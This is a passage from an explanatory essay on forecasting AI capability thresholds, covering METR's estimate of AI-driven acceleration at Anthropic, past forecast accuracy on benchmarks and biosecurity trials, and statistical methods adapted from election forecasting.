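That interval is too narrow for a threshold decision. Brinsa says it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, which in effect stretch or shrink parts of the scale, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. More scores on the same benchmarks would not solve this, because it is again a problem of units.

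Adding models from every developer lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may train less towards benchmarks than its competitors do. Only the first would make Anthropic's acceleration look larger than it was. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also inflate the ratio, and that period would be a poor choice for the "fastest extended progress" that Anthropic's policy calls for.

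METR settled on about 2, slightly above its AECI estimate, though its team was not unanimous. The evidence it could not publish presumably also pointed to a higher figure, but outside forecasters cannot judge how much weight that evidence deserves.

### The private August figure

Anthropic had published its own estimate in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The article also reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems.

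METR read a private version of the same risk report, in which Anthropic was less sure. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the figures there, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a ratio of 1.97. (The biology trial of Claude Opus 4.5 produced an uplift of 1.97 as well, but the two numbers have nothing to do with each other.)

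METR rightly suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate for 1.97, but a reader of the public version would have thought that Anthropic was still some distance from the threshold. However, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by 15 July, the date of the models in the report. METR considered a crossing plausible but did not conclude that it had happened.

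### One jump or a faster climb

Mowshowitz concedes that data from released models alone could have a more modest explanation, a single jump at Mythos Preview with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Newer internal models make this less plausible because they kept improving quickly after the jump. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had given in an earlier system card, to about 1.9.

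A jump and a faster trend can occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph in several ways. One version had a jump at Mythos Preview and a change of slope afterwards, and its new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the faster trend ten weeks later, to give researchers time to start using the new model, raised the multiple to 1.69. dprkay's best guess was that the multiple had reached about 2 only recently and had been nearer 1.5 for much of 2026. dprkay added that the error bars are so wide that the whole pattern could be noise.

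A reader redrew these lines from a published graph, without METR's internal data, but they still show that a reasonable analyst can get well below 2 from the same points. A test that allows for a jump before measuring the slope would be better than one that doesn't, but it would take longer because it needs more models after the jump.

### The chance that the true ratio exceeds 2

To see how much these differences matter, treat METR's interval as a bell curve for the logarithm of the ratio. Logarithms suit ratios because doubling and halving are then equally far from no change. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard deviations wide, so

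σ = (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5)/3.92 = 0.16,

and if *R* is the estimated ratio,

chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 = Φ((ln R − ln 2)/σ).

| Estimate | Where it comes from | Chance of exceeding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | METR, with all developers' models | 1% |
| 1.63 | dprkay, allowing for a jump | 10% |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's earlier figure | 15% |
| 1.9 | METR's main analysis | 37% |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from the private August report | 46% |
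| 2.1 | Hypothetical | 62% |

All of these probabilities are illustrative because they use the same spread for every estimate and leave out the uncertainty about which analysis is right. But they show that a small difference in *R* can reverse the answer. Raising *R* from 1.9 to 2.1 moves the probability from 37% to 62%, and that 0.2 difference is smaller than the effect of several ordinary choices in METR's analysis.

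The chance also depends on how an analyst reads the interval. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 1.5 and 2.8 is 2.05, not 1.9. Centring the bell curve at 2.05 would make the chance 56%. An analyst who had to write "crossed" or "not crossed" could therefore get either answer from the same published interval.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

A doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. METR roughly guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October, although other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to the pace rising further over the next year. This second finding bears on the policy's requirement that the trend should lead to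 more acceleration.

Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that AI now let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The share of the acceleration due to AI could affect the ratio. At 1.9 times the old rate, the acceleration is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times its old rate without AI's help. Its actual pace is then only 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6 times, the expected pace without AI. If Anthropic requires a doubling against that expected pace as well as against its fastest earlier progress, the measured ratio would have to reach about 2.7 with the same 80% share. A ratio of 2 would be enough if the comparison were only with earlier progress.

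People also confuse faster progress with more productive researchers, though the policy explicitly distinguishes the two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why they can differ greatly. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted evidence.

Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four without faster growth in compute, algorithms must contribute three units, triple their original contribution. If algorithms had contributed two thirds of the total to begin with, their contribution would have to grow to 2.5 times its original size.

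Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments, and experiments need compute. If labour and compute are equally important, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much effective labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of roughly 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's rough figure to about 10 times.

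If AI doubles what each researcher can do, algorithmic progress rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. If compute and algorithms contribute equally, total progress rises by a factor of only (1 + 1.41)/2, or about 1.2. Kwa (2026) estimated in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, based on an eightfold rise in merged code. Others at METR disagreed with the estimate. Even if Kwa was right, Anthropic would still have been far below this threshold.

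In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. By the same arithmetic, that would make total progress 2.2 times as fast, which is close to METR's estimate. This agreement is weak support at best, because employees voted with emoji reactions on Slack and METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence.

### One verdict on the trend and another on the model

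Anthropic's assessment of this threshold changed several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought the report's evidence did not establish this.

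Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, described the model's effect on the company's AI research as "in line with current trends". If the trend was already close to double the old rate, a model in line with it could still take Anthropic over the threshold.

The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to describe the threshold to investors. Zinner compared the successive filings:

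| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

METR published its assessment between the last two filings. Anthropic based its determination on the progress it expected, and did not say that the observed ratio had passed 2.

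The policy allows this, and there is a good argument for it. Benchmark scores show how productive research was some months ago, so a company that waits for a measured doubling will act late. Anthropic had already missed one acceleration that way. If the best estimate today is 1.9 and the pace is still rising, Anthropic can reasonably expect to pass 2, even though it probably hasn't yet.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation about future models, because Anthropic did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR said the redactions kept it from describing some material, including forecasts for future models. A measured slope ratio has wide error bars, but other analysts can at least refit the trend lines.

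Anthropic had concluded the day before that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. That conclusion is easy to defend for one of the two ways of meeting it, which requires the model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost. Anthropic said the model did not seem close to this. METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

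The verdict makes less sense for the doubling test, because only a series of models has a rate of progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to the system card's conclusion because METR had just estimated a pace of nearly twice the old rate. Someone who read only the card would have misjudged where the company stood.

Cotra had concluded on 6 November, four days before Anthropic's determination, that the company had already crossed the threshold. That conclusion relies on METR's overall judgement that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was the main reason it was still fast. It also measures the doubling only against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anyone who gives more weight to the 1.4 from all developers' models, or who requires a doubling relative to what Anthropic would achieve today without AI, will reach a more cautious conclusion.

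The published evidence alone seems to best support an estimate for October 2026 that is close to 2, and more likely below it than above. Anthropic's decision to treat the threshold as met was still sensible, because the difference between 1.9 and 2.1 is too small to justify different precautions and the company has seen the evidence that outsiders lack.

### Google DeepMind's index and OpenAI's proposal

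Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. A test like Anthropic's would not count an acceleration with those causes. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

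The two companies may be accelerating at different rates, or their indices may respond differently to the same kind of progress. Slope ratios are easier to compare than scores because the units cancel, but only if neither index stretches the upper part of its scale more than the other does. Outsiders can't check this when the benchmarks are private.

OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a common measure. It indicates how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower values are better. The analyst takes the probability *p* that the model gave to each correct next token, averages −ln *p* over the text, and raises *e* to that average. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing at random among four equally likely options.

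With a shared measure of this kind, every company could use the same text, nobody would have to choose a mix of benchmarks, and scores would not bunch up at 100%. But companies divide text into tokens differently, so they would have to convert their results to a common unit such as characters, and they would need text that no model had seen in training. The later training that makes a model useful for research can also fail to improve its predictions of ordinary text, or even worsen them, so perplexity might not reflect the progress that matters most for this threshold.

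It would not settle which units to use either. Suppose the best model's perplexity falls from 8 to 6 in one year and from 6 to 4 in the next. The drop is 2 in both years, so the slope ratio is 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, which falls by 0.29 in the first year and 0.41 in the second, so the ratio is 1.4.

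## How forecasts of scores and of threshold crossings have turned out

Some forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to compare with what happened. The most useful set comes from AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI. Around the start of 2025, it asked 421 people to forecast benchmark scores and OpenAI's risk ratings for the end of that year. Because the same group forecast both, any difference in accuracy between the two is unlikely to come from differences between the forecasters.

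### Five benchmark scores

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and listed the best score so far on each benchmark (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The respondents were not typical of the public, or even of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, most had some experience in AI, but no more than five years. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

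| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (an expert solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
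| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Most of these forecasts were good. Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and between 70% and 87% of these contained the result, depending on the benchmark. The group did much worse on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion, compared with a median forecast of $16 billion.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards, and these errors largely cancelled out when the two groups were pooled.

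The largest error was on Cybench, where respondents expected a score of 62%, which was 20 points too low. The survey gave the best result so far as 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45%. On a logistic curve, the same rise from 45% would have reached about 71%, so the outdated figure could explain almost half of the error. Epoch AI read the respondents' written reasons and found two other explanations. Some had not extrapolated the trend at all, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

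If Cybench's link curve is as steep as ARC-AGI's, an error of this size equals about 5 index points, or four months of progress at the recent rate.

### Three risk ratings

OpenAI's framework at the time rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas. The survey asked how likely each rating was to rise by the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
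| Cybersecurity reaches Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Biological and related weapons reach High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy reaches Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion reaches High | 40% | Void, because OpenAI removed the category | – |

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. For one question it is

(p − o)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

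The three medians average 0.26, so the group did no better than someone who answered 50% to every question. For comparison, *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of forecasting ability, gives 0.096 for superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.121 for the general public. Its questions were different, and many may have been easier.

Three questions are far too few to show that the group was bad at forecasting thresholds, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily have had the same result. Suppose the true chances were 60%, 30% and 65%. A forecaster who gave exactly those numbers would expect a score of about 0.23, barely better than saying 50% each time. The chance of all three events happening would be 12% if they were independent. They probably were not, since one strong model can raise several ratings at once, and with the strongest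 possible link between them the chance would be 30%.

The score also depends heavily on the biology question, whose answer is debatable. OpenAI rewrote the category in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question ambiguous. The final results counted it as a yes, and Epoch AI explained that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition. Without that question, the average falls from 0.26 to 0.14. If the answer had been no, the average would have been 0.12.

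However, the Brier score does not capture an error in timing. OpenAI's o3-mini reached Medium for autonomy and its Deep Research system reached Medium for cybersecurity before the company replaced the framework in April. A 60% or 65% chance spread evenly over a year implies only about a one-in-four chance of a crossing that soon. Most forecasters gave the crossings a better than 50% chance, but probably expected them later.

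The survey's cybersecurity results show that people don't always forecast scores better than threshold crossings. The group's worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench, yet it gave the cybersecurity rating a better than even chance of rising, and the rating rose. How close the outcome is to the threshold probably matters more than whether the question asks about a score or a crossing. A respondent who expected 62% on Cybench would have been wrong about whether a model would pass 75%, but right about 50% or 90%.

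### The virology test

A panel of specialists was far less accurate in its forecasts for a biology benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about a list of possible AI capabilities for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. One capability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants expected AI to do this after 2030.

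The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare human teams with current models. OpenAI's o3 matched the best team in April 2025, within months of the survey. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the average for individual expert virologists.

This was also a forecast of a test score, and it was more than five years too late, probably because participants didn't know how close models already were. AI Digest's respondents had recent scores to start from, although the one for Cybench was out of date. The institute measured the virologists only after its survey, so its participants had to guess both the starting point and how fast models would improve.

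The experts' median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best virology team. The higher estimate assumes a fairly strong link between answering questions about experiments and helping someone carry them out.

### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested part of that link in 2025. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from that summer, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results came in, 77 superforecasters and experts predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict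 Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. The median forecast implied that AI would more than double the success rate, but slightly fewer people succeeded with it than without it. The virologists, who knew the most about the subject, made the forecasts furthest from the result, though there were only 17 of them.

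The percentages correspond to five successes among 76 people and four among 77. With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the success rate with AI runs from 2% to 13%, so the median forecast of 27% was too high. But a similar interval for the ratio between the two groups is consistent with AI nearly tripling the success rate. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

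Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial with newer models was a 7% success rate in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help, but their new forecasts may be too low, because the models of late 2026 are much more capable than those in the trial.

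### Forecasting agent scores from one number

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues compared six statistical methods for forecasting the benchmark scores of AI agents, meaning models that use tools and work through a task on their own. Two of the methods predict the score directly from release date or training compute, using an S-shaped curve. The other four first fit a straight line to predict the best models' general capability from date or compute, then use an S-shaped curve to convert that capability into a benchmark score.

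Two measures of general capability were tried: the first factor behind several benchmark scores, and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A model's Elo rating rises when it wins these comparisons.

To compare the methods on past data, they again used the older of their 38 models to predict the newer ones. These are the typical errors for the best models at each date, in percentage points:

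| Method | Starting from release date | Starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the first factor | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Predicting a general measure from the date, and then the score from that measure, cut the error by a quarter to a third. This supports using an index as an intermediate step, although there were few leading models to test it on. The researchers used Elo ratings as the intermediate step in their real forecasts because almost every leading model had one, while many lacked results on the other benchmarks.

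| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | AI Digest survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench, for a typical error of 12 points. That is somewhat more than the 9.5 points in the tests on past data, but it seems respectable because the forecast covered most of a year and some of those tests covered only two months.

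The forecast for RE-Bench was less accurate. The researchers expected a model to reach a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model reached it about a year before their central estimate. That was inside the interval, but an interval of almost eight years is little help in planning safeguards. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the forecast was based on models run with little tuning, while the result was the best public score, from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Tuning can matter more than any of these forecasting errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one.

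Both the statistical method and the survey overestimated SWE-bench Verified and underestimated Cybench. A mistake about general progress would have pushed the forecasts for both benchmarks in the same direction, so much of the error must have been specific to each benchmark. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports another overestimate for SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Members of the project also took part in the AI Digest survey and did especially well on Cybench. Their worst results were on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, because they expected more progress than there was.

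### Forecasts for 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Todd suggests it would have been fairly accurate to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

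Todd's own forecasts from August 2025 were higher than most but still too low. Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score reached 94% by September. Todd also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models had passed 50% by the end of 2025.

Forecasters made a similar mistake in spring 2026, when they had more data. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, respondents forecast METR's time horizon for an 80% success rate. The best figure when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. According to Todd, models had already reached 3 hours in April, the month the survey opened.

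Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, METR's estimate for the years up to early 2025. Using the doubling time of roughly four months seen since 2024 would have given a forecast of about 6.4 hours. Todd had predicted 6 hours, which still seemed on track in October.

Progress was unusually fast in the period Todd chose, which makes anyone who habitually expects rapid progress look more accurate. But other forecasts from the same period also underestimated the pace. *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a check on ten predictions published in August, counted one as already wrong. That prediction was about whether a model without special help could play the video game Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one Pokémon game in May after months of play, and Claude Fable finished another in June in about 50 hours.

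AI Digest's next survey may give a better test. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists questions on benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Respondents had until 25 January 2026 to answer questions that run to the end of the year, so nobody can fully score the forecasts yet.

### Misjudging the trend, the link or the company

A forecaster can be wrong about a crossing because the index rises faster or slower than expected, because a given index value implies more or less ability than expected, or because the company makes an unexpected decision. After the 2024 British election, Hanretty separated errors in the vote forecast from errors in the seat model by rerunning the model with the true national vote. An AI forecaster can similarly check the trend by replacing the predicted index value with the actual one. But nobody knows the true location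 of a capability threshold, so errors about ability and errors about the company are harder to tell apart.

The errors in the time-horizon forecasts from spring 2026 came mainly from misjudging the trend. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old speed and the new one. That was reasonable at the time but became a poor assumption as the faster trend continued.

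Todd also admits to not fully appreciating that scores follow an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. This was probably the more important mistake on FrontierMath, where GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025. If the link curve has a slope of 0.2, close to ARC-AGI's, the old trend of 6 index points a year would have taken the best score to 66% by the end of 2026, about twice Todd's forecast of 32%. The newer trend of 14 points a year would have taken it to 95%.

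Forecasters have erred in both directions about what a score implies. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly from expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. In the laboratory trial, forecasters underestimated the gap between answering questions and helping a novice. Forecasters therefore can't correct for these errors by always predicting earlier crossings.

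In 2025, *AI and Biological Risk* predicted that AI would be able to help experts develop novel biological weapons by late 2026. It argued that models would by then reliably complete tasks that take a person eight hours, and that this should be enough. Todd's figure of 6 hours suggests that the prediction about task length was close. But it is still unknown whether eight-hour software tasks have much to do with weapons research, and the paper itself called such measures "very weak proxies".

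The AI Digest group's 30% forecast for biology probably had more to do with OpenAI's decision. Epoch AI thinks respondents mainly underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But the trial found no significant benefit from models of about the same period, so the respondents' doubts about real laboratory help may have been justified. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that it could help novices in this way. The trial doesn't settle the matter, because it covered only a few laboratory tasks and GPT-5.2 came later.

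A cautious company can make a large difference to the right forecast. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model really crosses a threshold this year, in which case the company will certainly say so. If it does not cross, there is a 40% chance that the company will treat it as crossed anyway, because it cannot rule that out. The chance of an announcement is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Someone who forecast only the capability would say 20%, and would look badly wrong after an announcement even if the model had not crossed.

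A forecast cited in *AI and Biological Risk* gave only a 65% chance that OpenAI would report a High rating for biological and related weapons by the end of 2025, even though the company was already treating GPT-5 as High. Doubt about whether such a precautionary decision counts may also explain why the forecast was not higher.

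## Ways to forecast a crossing with less error, and to act on the forecast

Election forecasters can improve on a national poll by polling the close districts, returning to the same polling stations at every election, or pooling data from all districts while allowing for differences between them. AI developers can adapt each of these methods. Some uncertainty about a threshold will always remain, so a developer also needs to decide how likely a crossing must be before it acts.

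### Testing the capability itself

Testing the capability that a threshold describes, or the closest safe stand-in, is the AI counterpart of polling a marginal district. Hanretty and colleagues built a model of Britain's 2015 election with the help of 187 constituency polls. Given the true national votes, its typical error was 2.6 points per constituency, compared with 3.8 for uniform swing. For a party expected to finish 3 points above the winning line, the smaller error would raise the forecast chance of winning from 78% to 87%.

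The constituency polls can't take all the credit for this, because the model also used other data and a better swing rule.

The wording of the question mattered a great deal. Many of the polls asked people how they would vote, then asked again with a reminder to think about their own constituency and its likely candidates. The researchers estimated that if 20% of people in a constituency chose the Liberal Democrats the first time, about 31% would choose them the second time. AI test results also depend on how hard the testers try to bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. OpenAI treats a single round of such testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

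Direct tests also go out of date. The constituency data for 2015 were 68 days old on average, so the researchers adjusted them for the change in the national polls since the data were collected. A developer can similarly update the result of a slow human trial by adding the growth in the index since the trial. At 16.4 points a year, the baseline rate that Anterola and colleagues used for Anthropic's models, the adjustment for 68 days would be about 3 points.

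Vaccaro and colleagues would trust a stand-in for a dangerous task only if it explained more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks. This is a low bar, because a test that explains 25% of the variation reduces the typical prediction error by only 13% (the remaining standard deviation is √0.75, or 87%, of the original).

### Repeating the same tasks

For a British exit poll, interviewers return to many of the polling stations they visited at the previous election, and analysts estimate how much the vote has changed at each one. If voters at one station always lean further towards Labour than the surrounding area, that lean affects both results equally, so it doesn't affect the estimated change.

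Repeating the same tasks on successive AI models has the same advantage. If each score has a standard error of *s* and the two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then

error in the change = s√(2(1 − ρ)).

If two scores each have a standard error of 5 points and come from unrelated tasks, the standard error of the change between them is 7.1 points. Using the same tasks for both lowers it to 3.2 points if the scores then have a correlation of 0.8.

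The UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network is a good example of a fixed test, since every model faced the same 32 steps and later models did not get an easier version.

Human trials are harder to repeat exactly. In their survey of trials, Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift of 2.1 from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, on a task about planning to acquire a biological weapon. The later card for Claude Opus 4 reported an uplift of 1.5 for Sonnet 3.7 on the same kind of task, and 2.5 for Opus 4. Comparing each model's figure from its own card gives a gain of 0.4, but the gain within the later card is 1.0. Developers should therefore include an older model in every new trial, even though this requires more participants.

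A test becomes less informative as it is reused, because models eventually solve every task and questions can leak into training data. A developer can keep the tasks private and replace a few in each round, leaving enough old ones to make results comparable across rounds.

### Pooling results without erasing differences

A single dangerous capability may have only a few good tests, so its measured level can be very noisy. Election forecasters handle a similar problem with multilevel regression, which combines each constituency's data with the pattern across all constituencies and gives that pattern more weight where local data are scarce.

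For one capability, the simplest version is a weighted average of the level that the index implies and the level that the specific test implies. The weight on the specific test is

w = σ²/(σ² + s²),

where *σ* is the usual size of local deviations and *s* is the standard error of the test. Suppose the index implies a level of 165, local deviations are usually about 4 points, and a cyber test puts the model at 171.

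| Standard error of the cyber test | Weight on the test | Combined estimate | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 64% | 168.8 | 2.4 points |
| 8 points | 20% | 166.2 | 3.6 points |

Either estimate is more precise than one based on the index or the cyber test alone. In 2024 Survation used the same approach to forecast constituency results, and its errors were smaller than those from uniform swing. Epoch AI's field indices don't yet adjust a model's noisy score in one field towards its general score in this way.

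Pooling underestimates a model that really is exceptional. If the model in the example is truly at 171, the pooled estimate from the noisy test reflects barely one point of its 6-point lead. A developer worried about missing a jump like Claude Mythos Preview's should treat a large gap between the raw and pooled results as a reason to run a better test.

The developer also has to know how closely the specific capability follows the index, and that relationship can change. Hanretty considered making Survation's model more like uniform swing by using the relationships seen just before the 2019 election. But constituency boundaries had changed since then, and nobody knew whether the old relationships would hold. An AI developer that has replaced most of its tests has much the same problem.

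### Saving human trials for models near a threshold

Large trials of uplift can take months, while companies release new models much more often. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to estimate a formula of the form

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ,

where *U* is the uplift, each *B* is a benchmark score, and each *β* is the change in uplift that goes with one more point on that benchmark. A developer would put a new model's scores into the formula and run a full trial only if the predicted uplift was above a level set in advance, with occasional spot checks on other models. Each danger would have its own benchmarks. For biology these might be graduate-level exams and tests of following instructions, and for cyber they might be coding and exploit-writing tests.

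The predicted uplift that triggers a trial should allow for the formula's error. Suppose the concern is an uplift above 2 and the formula's typical error is 0.4. A prediction of 1.6 leaves a 16% chance that the true uplift is above 2, and a prediction of 1.4 leaves a 7% chance. A developer that runs a trial whenever the chance is above 10% would test the model predicted at 1.6 but not the one predicted at 1.4.

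This seems a sensible way to use expensive trials, but Vaccaro and colleagues haven't tested it, and there is little data. Their survey lists nine experiments on harmful tasks, and four of those have no published uplift figure. A formula with three benchmarks could fit three trials perfectly and still fail to predict a fourth. Before developers could cut back on trials, they would have to run more of them on a common task.

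### Simulating several thresholds at once

A forecaster who is watching several thresholds can combine the sources of error in a simulation:

1. Start with the index value forecast for the model.
2. Draw one shared error at random and add it to that value for every capability.
3. For each capability, draw a local deviation and add it too.
4. For each capability, draw a threshold location from the range of plausible values.
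5. Record a crossing wherever the capability's level is at or above its threshold.
6. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often each threshold, or each combination of thresholds, is crossed.

For example, if the forecast is 165 and the shared error in one run is +3, the model is at 168. If its local deviation in biology is −1 and the biology threshold turns out to be 166, the model is at 167 in biology and has crossed the threshold.

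The shared error determines how often crossings happen together. Suppose three thresholds each have an even chance. Give the shared error a standard deviation of 5 points, local deviations 2 points and threshold locations 2.3 points. The correlation between the errors for any two capabilities is the shared part of the variance, 25/(25 + 4 + 5.3), or 0.73. With three even chances, the simulation's answer also has an exact formula,

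chance that all three are crossed = 1/8 + 3 arcsin(ρ)/(4π),

with the arcsine in radians.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| All three crossed | 12.5% | 32% |
| One or two crossed | 75% | 36% |
| None crossed | 12.5% | 32% |

The chance for each threshold is 50% in both columns. But a developer that assumes independence will probably plan for one or two crossings, when its staff are more likely to face three at once or none.

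The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks in Epoch AI's data is also 0.73, but forecast errors can be much less correlated than scores if most of the uncertainty is about where the thresholds lie. With a shared error of 2 points, local deviations of 3 and threshold uncertainty of 6, their correlation is only 0.08, and all three thresholds are crossed 14% of the time. The correlation would be higher if the forecaster had placed every threshold using the same mistaken assumption.

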